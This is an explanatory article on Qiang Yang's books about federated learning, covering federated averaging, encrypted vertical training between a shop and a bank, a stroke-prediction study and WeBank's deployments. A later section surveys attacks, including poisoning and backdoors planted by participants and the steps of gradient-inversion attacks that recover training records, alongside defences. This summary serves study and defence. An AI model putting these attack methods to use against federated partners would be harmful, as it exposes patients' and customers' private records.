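# Qiang Yang's books on federated learning and privacy-preserving computing

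## Why Qiang Yang turned to federated learning, and which books followed

Qiang Yang, a computer scientist from Beijing, has spent much of his career on the practical problem that the data an AI model needs are often scarce or belong to someone else. Between 2019 and 2023 he published three books, each with coauthors or coeditors, on how several organisations can learn from their combined data while each keeps its own data to itself. The main method is federated learning, in which several data owners train one model together. Each trains it on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The third book covers a wider group of methods, many of them from cryptography, under the name privacy-preserving computing.

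### From transfer learning to a bank

Yang took his first degree in astrophysics at Peking University, then earned master's degrees in astrophysics and computer science and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Maryland, according to *Prof. YANG Qiang*, his staff page at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU). He built his academic reputation at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). An older biography, HKUST(GZ)'s *YANG Qiang 杨强*, lists him as head of HKUST's computer science department and director of its Big Data Institute, and as a founding director of Noah's Ark, the research laboratory of the telecoms company Huawei, from 2012 to 2014.

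In those years Yang studied transfer learning, which adapts what a model has learned on one dataset to another with few examples. For example, a model trained on thousands of book reviews to tell praise from complaint can be adapted to judge reviews of kitchen appliances using a much smaller sample. Yang and Sinno Jialin Pan published a survey of the field in 2010. Transfer learning eases a shortage of data, but somebody still has to hold both datasets, or at least the model trained on the first.

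Yang then became chief AI officer of WeBank, an online lender backed by the internet company Tencent, while holding a chair at HKUST, as China Banking News' *WeBank Appoints Yang Qiang as Chief AI Officer* reported. Swiss Re's *Qiang Yang Professor of Engineering Hong Kong University of Science and Technology*, a speaker profile from his time there, describes WeBank as China's first internet-only bank, with more than 100 million customers. A bank without branches has to judge borrowers largely from data, and other companies hold much of the information it needs.

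Yang has since left WeBank for PolyU, whose *Welcome On Board* (2025) lists the WeBank post as his previous role. He joined on 1 April 2025 as half-time chair professor of artificial intelligence, chief AI officer of the university and director of its AI academy. On 1 April 2026 the academy opened a Research Institute for Federated Learning with Yang as director, according to PolyU's *Establishment of Research Institute for Federated Learning (RIFL)* (2026). Its co-director is Yang Liu, second author of his first book, who also worked at WeBank and was a research lead in its AI department from 2018 to 2021, according to her web page.

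### Why the data stay apart

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave the fullest early statement of the problem in *Federated Machine Learning: Concept and Applications*, a journal article published that February. They begin with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 after training on 300,000 games. They point out that hardly any industry has a comparable collection of data. A shop that wants to recommend products knows its goods and what each customer bought, but the customer's bank, not the shop, knows what the customer can afford. The shop and the bank each have a data silo, a store of data that law, competition or technology keeps apart from others.

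Why not simply merge them? Two kinds of obstacle stand in the way, and they work differently.

One reason was the law. The European Union began to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The regulation requires businesses to explain in plain language what they do with personal data, gives people a right to have their data deleted, and provides for heavy fines. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, forbids internet businesses to leak or tamper with the personal information they collect, and requires their contracts for trading data with third parties to include data-protection duties. Such rules affected the usual supply chain of AI, in which one firm collected data, a second cleaned and merged them, and a third built models to sell. Yang and colleagues write that these transactions violate laws such as the GDPR because users may have no idea what the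 models will be for. That claim is too sweeping, since the GDPR lets firms share personal data on several grounds, including the person's consent. But a bank's lawyers would probably have rejected most such deals after 2018, which is enough to support the argument.

The other obstacle is commercial. Companies do not want to show a rival, or even a partner, who their customers are and how much those customers spend. According to the 2019 article, even departments of a single company strongly resist combining their data. This obstacle would remain even without privacy laws. A method that satisfies the regulator may therefore still fail to persuade the company, which will ask what it gets in return, and this problem runs through all of Yang's later work on the subject.

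Yang opened a slide lecture, *An Introduction to Federated Learning*, with the same two obstacles. The slides go from data silos to the GDPR, the Chinese law and a Californian privacy act of 2018, and then to corporate confidentiality, with clinical trial data as an example of where sharing fails. Yang states on one slide that more than 80 per cent of the world's enterprise information is in silos, but gives no source, and the figure is best read as rhetorical. The proposed solution is to "Move models instead of data", which Yang explains by comparing models to sheep and data to grass. Companies used to buy grass from many farms and bring it to the sheep. With federated learning, they lead the sheep from farm to farm and the grass stays where it grew.

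### One round of federated averaging

The method behind the slogan came from Google. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) wanted to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones, such as a model that predicts the next word on a keyboard. This data is useful because it differs from what is on the public web, but it is often private, so users are reluctant to upload it. The researchers named their approach federated learning and introduced federated averaging, the algorithm that most explanations still start with.

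A model of this kind is a long list of numbers called weights, and training means adjusting them to reduce the model's errors. In each round of federated averaging, a central server sends the current weights to a random selection of participants. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends the new weights back. The server averages them, and the next round starts from that average.

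The average takes account of how much data each participant has. Suppose two hospitals take part, one with 100 patient records and the other with 300, and follow a single weight. After training on its own patients the small hospital returns a value of 2.0 and the large one 4.0. The server counts 400 records in all and computes

(100/400) × 2.0 + (300/400) × 4.0 = 0.5 + 3.0 = 3.5.

A plain average, 3.0, would have given each patient at the small hospital three times the influence of a patient at the large one. The server repeats this calculation for every other weight. The smallest network in the Google experiments had 199,210 weights, and another had nearly 1.7 million. Both hospitals then receive the new list, with 3.5 in that position, and train again.

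If each hospital took only one small training step before reporting, the result would match ordinary training on the pooled records, because averaging the two models after one step is the same as averaging the two corrections. But this would be slow, since phones take part only when they are charging and on free wi-fi, and McMahan and colleagues expected each to manage a few rounds a day. So they let every participant take many steps between reports, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with the one-step version.

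It was not clear in advance that this would work, because averaging two separately trained networks can produce one that is worse than either. The Google group tested this by training two networks on separate sets of 600 images of handwritten digits. The average was bad when the networks started from different random points, but when they started from the same point, it did markedly better on the full set of images than either network alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending everyone the same model.

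In the hospital example, the weights travel in both directions, and the server also has to know the record counts, 100 and 300. The patient records stay in the two buildings, but the server may still learn something about the patients from the model updates. An update consists of the weights or gradients a participant sends after training, where a gradient is the set of numbers that determine how each weight should change. Updates are computed from the records and can carry traces of them. McMahan and colleagues give an example in a footnote. If a simple language model has a separate weight for each word, the gradient is nonzero only for words in the user's text, so anyone who sees it can tell exactly which words the user typed. They expected updates in general to contain much less information than the raw data. They also thought it would be harder to attack the sum of many gradients from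 a dense model, such as an image network, where no weight belongs to a single word. But they granted that attacks were still possible and did not claim that the method was private by itself.

### From phones to companies

Google's phones all hold the same kind of data about different people. In a table with one row per person and one column per fact, each phone holds different rows with the same columns. Data is divided the same way between the hospitals above, and between two regional banks with similar business and few common customers. Yang and colleagues call federated learning on data divided this way horizontal federated learning.

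WeBank had a different problem, which a slide from Yang's lecture illustrates. The bank wants to predict which small firms will fall behind on their loans. For each firm it has a credit score from the central bank and a figure for the risk of late payment. It does not have the amounts the firms invoiced over the last three and six months, but another enterprise does. In the slide's illustrative table, four firms have the same credit score of 600, but their risk of late payment ranges from 0.15 to 0.90. The score alone cannot distinguish them, though the invoice amounts might.

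Federated averaging does not work here because the bank's part of the model has a weight for credit scores and the other enterprise's part has weights for invoices, so there are no matching weights to average. The enterprise also could not train its part alone, because only the bank knows who paid late. The two must identify the firms they have in common and then compute each training step jointly, under encryption, so that neither sees the other's columns. This is vertical federated learning, and the 2019 article presents it as the natural form for a bank and an online retailer in the same city, whose customers are largely the same people.

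The article proposes federated transfer learning for the hardest case, in which the partners share few customers and few kinds of data, such as a Chinese bank and an American retailer. The method draws on transfer learning, Yang's earlier subject. The partners use the small overlap to learn a common way of describing both sets of customers, which then lets them make predictions about customers only one of them has.

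Less of this was new than the later publicity suggests. The article cites 2002 work by Jaideep Vaidya and Chris Clifton on finding patterns in data split by columns, and a 2017 paper by Stephen Hardy and others that trained a model on such data with encryption and already had "federated learning" in its title. Yang's group extended Google's term to cover all of this work, sorted the cases by which rows and columns the parties share, and made companies the main users. They also set a standard for success, which is that the federated model's accuracy should come within a small margin, written δ, of the accuracy of a model trained on pooled data. This definition is clear but awkward to apply in practice, because the partners could measure the margin only by pooling their data, which they cannot do. Researchers can check it on public datasets that they split up themselves.

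The move from phones to companies also changed who has to be satisfied. A phone owner contributes a little data and gets a better keyboard, while a bank contributes a valuable asset to a partnership of equals, where no one party is in charge as Google is with its phones. Yang and colleagues therefore call federated learning a business model as well as a technology. In 2019 they sketched a "data alliance" whose members would record their contributions on a blockchain and divide the profits accordingly, but they gave no formula for what a contribution is worth.

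The same four authors had published a short forerunner of the article in Chinese in 2018, in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. Three of them, Yang, Liu and Tianjian Chen, later co-wrote the first book, which came out ten months after the article and adopted its three-way division of the field.

### The books and their dates

That first book is a textbook, *Federated Learning* (2020), by Yang, Liu and four colleagues; five of the six authors were at WeBank. A Chinese edition was on sale by 18 May 2020, when Huanqiu's *微众银行发布AI战略书籍 全球首本《联邦学习》专著面世* (2020) announced it as the world's first systematic book on the subject and said it had taken two years of work. The second, *Federated Learning: Privacy and Incentive* (2020), is a collection of 19 chapters by many authors, which Yang edited with Lixin Fan of WeBank and Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Yang wrote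 the third, *Privacy-preserving Computing for Big Data Analytics and AI*, with Kai Chen, an HKUST specialist in computer networks, and only one of its eleven chapters is about federated learning.

| Book | Authors or editors | Publisher | Language and date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Federated Learning* | Qiang Yang, Yang Liu, Yong Cheng, Yan Kang, Tianjian Chen, Han Yu | Morgan & Claypool, now Springer; Chinese edition from Publishing House of Electronics Industry | English, December 2019; Chinese, by May 2020 | 207 pages (English) |
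| *Federated Learning: Privacy and Incentive* | Editors: Qiang Yang, Lixin Fan, Han Yu | Springer | English, November 2020 | 286 pages |
| *Privacy-preserving Computing for Big Data Analytics and AI* | Kai Chen, Qiang Yang | Publishing House of Electronics Industry; Cambridge University Press | Chinese, 2022; English, October–November 2023 | 271 pages (English) |

Yang also coauthored a Chinese practice manual, *联邦学习实战* ("Federated Learning in Practice"), which appeared in 2021.

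Library catalogues and citations give different dates for two of these books because publishers often print the next year's date in books they release late in the year. The textbook came out on 19 December 2019 with a 2020 copyright, and Yang cites it in his slides as a 2019 book. Springer gives a third date, June 2022, for the e-book it issued under its own name. The Cambridge book went online on 26 October 2023 and into print on 16 November, according to Chen and Yang's page at Cambridge University Press, but its copyright page gives 2024 as the year of first publication in English.

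## The textbook "Federated Learning" and its Chinese edition, 2019–2020

In the textbook, Yang and colleagues set out to show that federated learning "can become the foundation of next-generation machine learning" and serve responsible AI. Judging by the publisher's description, "responsible" mainly means respecting privacy and the confidentiality of business data.

The book has 11 chapters, which move from the tools to their uses. After the introduction, chapter 2 covers the privacy techniques. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without learning anything else about each other's inputs. Differential privacy adds random noise, so that one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. Chapter 3 explains how to spread training over many machines, and chapters 4 to 6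 cover horizontal, vertical and transfer learning in turn. Chapter 7 explains how to reward participants. The remaining chapters cover uses in vision, language and recommendation, then reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), and finally selected applications and an outlook.

In his slides, Yang cites the opening chapter page by page. The first two pages cover privacy law and data silos, and page 3 introduces the idea of moving models instead of data. The analogy for this idea, in which sheep walk to the grass, appears somewhere between pages 4 and 7. Pages 7 to 10 cover the three-way division of the field.

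### What matching adds and what it loses

The division is based on a dataset's features, its labels (the outcomes the model should predict) and the people in it. In horizontal federated learning, the partners' datasets differ only in the people they cover. In vertical federated learning they differ in features and labels, and in federated transfer learning they differ in all three.

Yang illustrates the vertical case with a shop and a bank. The shop has seven customers, U1 to U7, and three features for each. The bank also has seven, with two features each and a yes-or-no outcome. Only four people appear on both lists, and lining them up gives this table:

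| Customer | X1 (shop) | X2 (shop) | X3 (shop) | X4 (bank) | X5 (bank) | Outcome (bank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 9 | 80 | 600 | 6000 | 600 | No |
| U2 | 4 | 50 | 550 | 5500 | 500 | Yes |
| U3 | 2 | 35 | 520 | 7200 | 500 | Yes |
| U4 | 10 | 100 | 600 | 6000 | 600 | No |

The bank gains three features, but three of its seven customers drop out of the training data. The companies have data on ten people in total, and the joint model is trained on only four of them. Horizontal learning instead adds people and leaves the features unchanged.

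If the overlap is small, the bank may do better with its own records than with a vertical partnership. The bank in this example needs no partner, because every customer with 500 in column X5 is a "yes" and every customer with 600 is a "no", including the three it loses. The numbers are only an illustration, but a real bank should also check whether its own data is enough before it pays for anyone else's.

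Transfer learning is for the people whom matching leaves out. The shop has data on U5, U6 and U7, but nobody has outcomes for them. The method's weakness is that as the overlap shrinks, the partners need transfer learning more but have fewer examples for learning a common description of both datasets.

Much of the field has adopted the three-way scheme. Liang, Zeng and Chen (2022), in a Chinese survey, treat the three types as the ones the industry recognises, and *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (2024) also divides federated learning into three, citing the 2019 article. But *Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), another survey, uses only horizontal and vertical. The two-way division has some merit, because "horizontal" and "vertical" describe how the data are distributed, whereas transfer learning is a technique for cases that fit neither description.

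### One training step between a shop and a bank

How can two companies train on a table that neither may see? Yang and colleagues work through the simplest case in their 2019 article. Linear regression gives each feature a weight, multiplies and adds up. The shop can do this for its own columns and the bank for its own, so each gets a partial score for every customer. The prediction is the sum of the two, and

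error = shop's partial score + bank's partial score − true value.

Suppose that for one customer the shop's partial score is 0.3, the bank's is 0.5 and the true value is 1. The error is 0.3 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.2, so the prediction is too low. To correct one of its weights, the shop multiplies the error by the customer's value for that feature. If the value is 2, this customer contributes −0.4 to the gradient. (The article drops a constant factor of 2, which only changes the size of the step.)

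The shop should get its −0.4 without seeing the bank's score or the true value, and the bank should not see the shop's 0.3 or its 2. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible because the error and the gradient need only two operations. With the Paillier scheme, which Yang describes in his slides, anyone can add two encrypted numbers and get the encrypted sum, or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one and get the encrypted product. Writing E(0.3) for an encrypted 0.3, the steps are:

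1. The companies run a private matching protocol and learn which customers they share.
2. A coordinator, whom both trust, creates a pair of keys. It gives both companies the public key, which encrypts, and keeps the private key, which decrypts.
3. The shop sends E(0.3) to the bank. The bank adds its own part, 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, in encrypted form. It now has E(−0.2), which it cannot read, and sends it to the shop.
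4. The shop multiplies by 2 and gets E(−0.4). It does the same for every shared customer and adds up the results. Then it adds a random number that only it knows, called a mask. With this one customer and a mask of 7, it sends E(6.6) to the coordinator. The bank treats its own features the same way.
5. The coordinator decrypts 6.6 and sends it back. The shop subtracts 7, recovers −0.4 and raises its weight. With a step size of 0.1 the weight goes up by 0.04, and this customer's partial score rises from 0.3 to 0.38.

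The bank also sends the coordinator the encrypted total error so the partners can see whether training is still making progress. Then the steps from the third onwards repeat with the new weights.

Yang and colleagues call the method lossless because each company gets exactly the gradient it would have got from pooled records. That is correct for linear regression. Logistic regression, the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome like the one in the table, involves a logarithm, which Paillier encryption cannot handle. The standard remedy is to replace the logarithm with a polynomial approximation, which loses some accuracy.

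Encryption also makes training much slower. Yang's slides describe BatchCrypt, a method that packs many gradients into one long number before encrypting them. It made training 23 to 93 times faster than the ordinary procedure and cut network traffic by a factor of 66 to 101, with an accuracy loss below 1 per cent.

### What the protocol takes on trust

With one customer, the steps above would let the shop work out the bank's error. The shop could divide its −0.4 by 2 and subtract its own 0.3 to get −0.5, the bank's score minus the true value. Adding up over many customers protects against this. In each round the shop receives one total per feature, and Yang and colleagues assume far more customers than features, so the shop has too few equations to solve for the unknowns. In Yang's table, it would have three totals and four unknown errors.

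The security argument also assumes that both companies are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Yang and colleagues describe how the shop could cheat by submitting zeros for everything except one feature of one customer, and then working out the bank's partial score for that customer. They reply that the shop still could not recover the bank's features or weights, and that the false input would distort the next round and alert the bank, which would stop. The second point is hard to rely on, because nothing in the protocol checks the inputs, and a bank that sees an odd round of training has no obvious way to tell fraud from bad data.

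A bigger assumption is that the coordinator is honest. If it secretly worked with the bank, the bank could give it the encrypted scores received from the shop, and the coordinator could decrypt them all. The article proposes giving the role to a government body or a secure area of a processor, such as Intel's SGX. Two companies that distrust each other may not find a third party they both trust, and Yang notes in later slides that some designs don't need one. For example, in the federated transfer learning protocol he presents, the two partners exchange public keys directly.

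Finally, both sides learn who is on both lists. This overlap is itself information about people, although Yang's slide on matching describes the two sides as learning the overlap "but nothing else". The shop finds out that U1 to U4 have accounts at this bank. That may be harmless, but it would not be if one partner were a debt adviser or a psychiatric clinic. The 2019 article describes a service based on this disclosure, in which two banks compare encrypted lists to find customers who borrow from one to repay the other. Customers who borrow from only one bank stay hidden, but innocent customers who borrow from both are exposed.

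The companies also remain commercially dependent on each other after training, because each has only the weights for its own features and every prediction about a new customer requires both. If the bank stops working with the shop, it loses the shop's part of the model.

### Five hospitals and one stroke model

The clearest early evidence of benefit is for horizontal federated learning. In *Privacy-Preserving Technology to Help Millions of People* (2020), Ju, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to predict strokes from the records of five hospitals in a central Chinese city, which Yang's slides identify as Yichang. The team came mostly from WeBank and Tencent and included Han Yu and two of the textbook's WeBank authors, Yang Liu and Tianjian Chen. Medical experts chose 119 features, such as blood pressure and earlier heart disease, and the hospitals trained a small neural network by federated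 averaging.

The researchers compared training at each hospital alone, federated training across all five hospitals, and training one model on all the records in one place. They ran each arrangement five times and tested every model on patients from the whole city. They measured the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen stroke patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person without a stroke. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

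| Training | Mean AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A alone | 0.812 | 0.027 |
| Hospital B alone | 0.799 | 0.062 |
| Hospital C alone | 0.797 | 0.067 |
| Hospital D alone | 0.720 | 0.035 |
| Hospital E alone | 0.701 | 0.026 |
| Federated | 0.813 | 0.018 |
| Centralised | 0.814 | 0.014 |

Federated training performed only 0.001 worse than centralised training, which meets the requirement in the 2019 definition. Hospitals D and E, where fewer than 1 per cent of patients had a confirmed stroke, gained 13 and 16 per cent. Yang's slides give the gains as more than 10 and more than 20 per cent, but the second figure does not match the published table.

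Hospital A, however, which had about half of all the patients, gained 0.001, far less than the variation between runs. The hospital that contributed most therefore got no measurable benefit, and on these numbers its director would have no medical reason to join.

The design may also exaggerate the gains of the small hospitals. Ju and colleagues tested on patients from the whole city, so a model trained only at hospital E was tested on kinds of patients that its training data may not have included. E's doctors need to know how well the federated model works for their own patients, but the paper does not report that. It also does not explain how the team trained the centralised model if no records left the hospitals. Still, the basic result is believable, and larger reviews have since found the same pattern.

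### WeBank's own figures, FATE and a standard

The public evidence for vertical federated learning, which mattered most to the bank, is thinner and comes mainly from WeBank. In his slides Yang reports that its system had run for more than two years, handled datasets with around 100 million records and answered more than 40 million online queries. He credits federated learning with improving recall, the share of real cases that a model catches, by 15 per cent in anti-money-laundering work, and he reports a gain of more than 50 per cent in audit efficiency. The slides give no baseline for either figure and don't describe a test. They also mention an "ecosystem" of more than 530 organisations, but 164 of those were universities, so this is not a count of companies using the method. The figures make it likely that WeBank made serious use of federated learning, but they don't show how much it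 helped.

Outsiders could try the method with FATE, WeBank's open-source federated learning platform. WeBank released the first version in early 2019, and the project joined the Linux Foundation that June. The stroke team built its system with FATE. *2021 Global Report of Federated Learning Research and Application Trend*, a Tsinghua University report (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), lists FATE as one of the three most popular open-source frameworks in the field, alongside Google's TensorFlow Federated and OpenMined's PySyft.

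WeBank also led work on a standard at the IEEE, the international engineering association. IEEE 3652.1 came out in March 2021 after six working-group meetings with more than 20 members. It is a guide to the architecture and application of federated learning and covers ten kinds of use. Yang calls it the first international standard on the subject. It gives companies a useful common vocabulary for negotiating partnerships, but it does not certify that any particular system is safe.

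### How readers received the book

Zhang Bo, the head of Tsinghua's AI institute, wrote the foreword to the Chinese edition. He praised the book for going from principles and algorithms to platforms and cases, and attributed its practical value to the authors' work on FATE. He also counted four basic types of federated learning, probably because reinforcement learning has its own chapter. Gao Wen of Peking University, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the machine learning researcher Zhou Zhihua, among others, also endorsed the book.

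All this comes from a Huanqiu article that reads as company publicity and presents the book as a sign that the technology had matured. The "world's first" claim was made by or on behalf of WeBank. Zhang and colleagues in Beijing claim more modestly that the book was the first comprehensive and systematic account in Chinese. Their list of books supports this, since the other three they found all date from 2021. They recommend it as a first book to read on the subject.

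No scholarly review of the book or course syllabus assigning it has been found. A copy of its Goodreads page shows five ratings, averaging 4.2 out of 5, and one review, from August 2025. The reviewer, Yaroslav Kuntsevych, finds the book clear and concise but sometimes technical for beginners, and notes that it lacks newer advances. Researchers including Ju and colleagues cite the book, but the article was more influential. The article had 986 citations by 31 May 2021, the third most in the field, behind two Google papers.

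### The forecast after seven years

Most people now associate AI with models that are not built on federated learning. *Foundational Models and Federated Learning* (2025) points out that companies train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, centrally on large and diverse datasets. The textbook assumed that the data AI needs are locked in silos, but the makers of language models made great progress without siloed data by using the enormous amount of text on the public web.

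This does not refute the case for federated learning on records that never reach the web, such as medical files and bank transactions, where the technical promise has held up rather well. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of 160 articles with 8,149 comparisons. Centralised training did better in 78 per cent of comparisons on measures such as accuracy, but in only 51 per cent on measures of ranking such as the AUC. Where both methods were good enough for clinical use, the median difference was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Decentralised models were more accurate than models trained at a single site in 83 per cent of comparisons. Garcia-Dias and colleagues argue that the comparison with single-site models is the one that matters, because hospitals often have no lawful way to pool their records.

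Yet Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) conclude, in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, that adoption of federated learning between organisations remains limited. They interviewed 21 people who had worked on it, including hospital and bank staff, software providers and researchers. They also conclude that the most prominent systems in regular use still run across phones and other personal devices, where Google began. The obstacles were mostly organisational: partners had not heard of the method, could not make a business case for it, did not trust one another or could not establish what privacy law required. Few interviewees saw communication overhead as a major problem, although researchers have written a great deal about reducing it. The sample is small and, because the interviewees all had experience of the method, should if anything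 lean towards the successes.

Medicine offers the best examples of real use. A German network called RACOON connects all 38 of the country's university clinics, and six of them have run federated training on real data. But Garcia-Dias and colleagues report that most healthcare projects stop at the trial stage, because each new collaboration has to settle its rules and approvals from scratch. They demonstrated their own platform between one site in Britain and one in Thailand, using synthetic chest X-rays.

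Yang's own forecast, as quoted by Huanqiu, was a little narrower than the book's. He described federated learning as the basis for large-scale collaboration in next-generation AI. That could still come true, though the interviews found no collaboration on that scale.

Researchers have meanwhile begun to combine federated learning with the large models instead of offering it as a replacement. *Foundational Models and Federated Learning* considers how federated learning might allow such models to be trained on private data, or how partners might jointly adapt a finished model. Han Yu, who cowrote the textbook, coedited *Federated Learning in the Age of Foundation Models* (2025), which *Research Programmes* lists among his books. Some uses involve no joint training. In one of the two applications that Garcia-Dias and colleagues demonstrated, the platform sends finished models to each hospital,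 which tests them on its own patients and returns only the scores.

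## The edited volume "Federated Learning: Privacy and Incentive", 2020

Even when data stays in place, model updates may reveal the records they came from, and a company with good data still needs a reason to take part. The second book is mostly about these two problems. *Federated Learning 2020* (2020), the book's entry in dblp, an online index of computer science publications, lists 8 chapters on privacy, 7 on incentives and 4 on applications.

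Yang coauthored five of the chapters. Two, a survey of threats and a proposed defence, are in the privacy part. One describes a game-like tool for studying incentives, and the other two cover recommendation systems and predicting diabetes across organisations. The remaining application chapters are about open banking and deaths in intensive care. The chapters are separate papers by different groups, some of which disagree with each other.

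### Who might attack

*Threats to Federated Learning* by Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020), which opens the book with Jun Zhao added as a fourth author, classifies attacks in three ways. The attacker may be an insider, meaning the server or a participant, or an outsider who listens in on the traffic or uses the finished model. The attacker may also be semi-honest, only studying the messages it receives, or malicious, altering, replaying or withholding them. The attack may come during training or afterwards, when the model is in use. The survey concentrates on insiders during training, who can do the most damage.

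Some insiders try to spoil the model, an attack called poisoning. A participant can relabel all its handwritten 1s as 7s, so that the joint model learns to confuse them. It can also plant a backdoor, so that a small stamp on an image triggers a wrong answer. The model still works on ordinary images, so the other participants notice nothing. Tampering with the model update is more effective than tampering with the data, but takes more skill. One attacker can also pose as many participants.

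Other insiders try to extract information about the training data. They may reconstruct a typical example of a category, or find out whether a known person's record was in the training set, which could reveal a diagnosis. They may infer a property unrelated to the model's task, such as when a certain person first appears in someone's photos. In the worst case, they recover the records themselves.

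Lyu and colleagues consider these inference attacks more likely among companies than among phone users. A federation of companies has only a handful of members, with capable engineers and frequent participation, whereas a phone is one of thousands or millions, has little computing power and seldom takes part twice. Yang's move from phones to companies therefore made the privacy problem harder. It also weakened one defence, because differential privacy applied to whole participants needs thousands of them, and with only a few the model fails to converge. In their survey, Lyu and colleagues found no published research on threats to federated transfer learning and little on threats to vertical learning, the kind that matters most to a bank.

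### Reading a record from a gradient

A single artificial neuron is enough to show why updates leak. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. Suppose that raising this total slightly would raise the model's error at a rate of 0.5. The bias feeds straight into the total, so its gradient is 0.5. Each weight acts through its input, so its gradient is 0.5 times that input. If the record is (2, 3), the participant sends a bias gradient of 0.5 and weight gradients of 1.0 and 1.5. The server divides:

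1.0 / 0.5 = 2 and 1.5 / 0.5 = 3.

It now has the exact record. Fan, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning*, derive the same relation for a whole layer of neurons.

Averaging gradients over several records helps hide each one. If we add a second record, (4, 1), with the same error rate of 0.5, its gradients are 0.5, 2.0 and 0.5, and the averages over both records are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0. Division now gives (3, 2), which matches neither record. But a real network has many neurons, and a neuron that responds to only one record in the batch still reveals that record.

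Simple division does not recover the input of a deep network with many kinds of layers. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, the conference paper behind the chapter by Zhu and Han, found another way. The attacker needs the model, which every participant has, and one participant's gradient. The attack then works as follows:

1. Make up a random input and a random label.
2. Compute the gradient that this invented example would produce.
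3. Measure its squared distance from the real gradient.
4. Adjust the invented example, leaving the model alone, to shrink the distance, and repeat.

As the gradients become more similar, the invented example usually turns into the real one. Zhu and colleagues recovered photographs of faces and objects almost pixel for pixel. With text, they started from random words and, after 30 rounds of adjustment, recovered most of three sentences from a conference web page.

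Zhu and colleagues tested their attack under conditions that favoured the attacker. They used untrained networks and replaced a standard component with the smoother sigmoid function, because their method needs smooth gradients. The attack worked only for batches of up to 8 images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Still, the results disproved the common assumption that gradients were safe to share.

The same paper tested defences on an image task with 100 categories:

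| Change to the gradients | Model accuracy | Stops the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.0001 | 75.6% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.001 | 73.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | 45.3% | Yes |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.1% | No |
| 8-bit integers | 53.7% | Yes |

Adding enough noise to stop the attack ruined the model. Zhu and colleagues preferred pruning, which sets the smallest gradients to zero. Pruning more than 20 per cent of the gradients made the recovered images unrecognisable, and earlier researchers had pruned over 99 per cent without losing accuracy. Zhu and colleagues considered cryptography the most secure defence but thought the available methods too restricted. In a longer survey, *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020), Lyu, Yu and colleagues add that encryption may require too many resources at large scale. They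 also warn that participants who distrust one another will each add as much noise as possible, and the errors will accumulate at the server.

### The reply from Yang's group

In the next chapter, Fan, Yang and five others are less hopeful about pruning. They argue that attackers can reconstruct data even when participants hold back a substantial part of their gradients. To compare defences, they multiply the model's accuracy by the error in the attacker's reconstruction and average the product over different strengths of protection. A model with 70 per cent accuracy scores 0.70 if the relative error is 1.0, when the reconstruction shows little of the original image, and 0.07 if the error is 0.1.

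On a ten-category image task, with attacks on one image at a time, adding noise scored 0.57. Sharing only the largest 5 or 30 per cent of gradients, which resembles pruning, scored 0.55 and 0.57. When the noise was larger than the gradients, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent.

Their alternative is a "secret polarization network", in which each participant adds a second branch to the network and keeps that branch's weights private. Training both branches together changes the shared gradients in a way the server cannot calculate, which disturbs the attack as noise would. The second branch also learns to separate the categories, so it improves the model instead of harming it. The method scored 0.69, and on the 100-category task it scored 0.35, against 0.23 for noise.

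The gain is real, but the claim of "theoretically guaranteed" protection is too strong. The theorem proves that an attacker's error stays within a limit when the disturbance is small. A large disturbance removes that limit, so attacks will probably fail, but the theorem does not prove that they all will. Fan and colleagues also tested their method only against a semi-honest attacker and did not compare it experimentally with encryption.

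### Attacks under realistic conditions

For images, later work suggests that the original kind of attack, Zhu and colleagues' gradient matching, is fairly weak in practice. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three families of attack in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. They found that gradient matching makes the fewest assumptions but performs poorly with large batches, large images or several training steps between reports. Federated averaging uses many such steps, so it gives some protection. Attacks that use an image generator depend on extra data or particular network designs. Attacks that calculate the data directly work well, but they require the server to tamper with the model, which the researchers expected participants to notice. Guo and colleagues advise participants to avoid the sigmoid function, use larger batches and more local steps, and check every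 model the server sends.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, go further and judge that a server following the protocol is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern networks by gradient matching, even from a batch of one image. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, but the team strengthened the attack before reporting that it failed.

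Their conclusion covers only that kind of attack, and newer attacks avoid some of its limits. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, calculate the data directly without tampering with the model. From one round of training, they recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128. But each participant in their test reported after a single training step, which is the easiest case to attack. Inspecting the network's design may not reveal tampering by the server, since the attack in *ARES* (2026) handles realistic batch sizes without altering the design.

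Extra training steps do not seem to protect text much either. In *SOMP* (2026), researchers attacked updates from GPT-2, a small language model, trained on film reviews. The recovered text scored about 95 out of 100 for word overlap with the original, even when the participant went through its data 20 times before sending its update.

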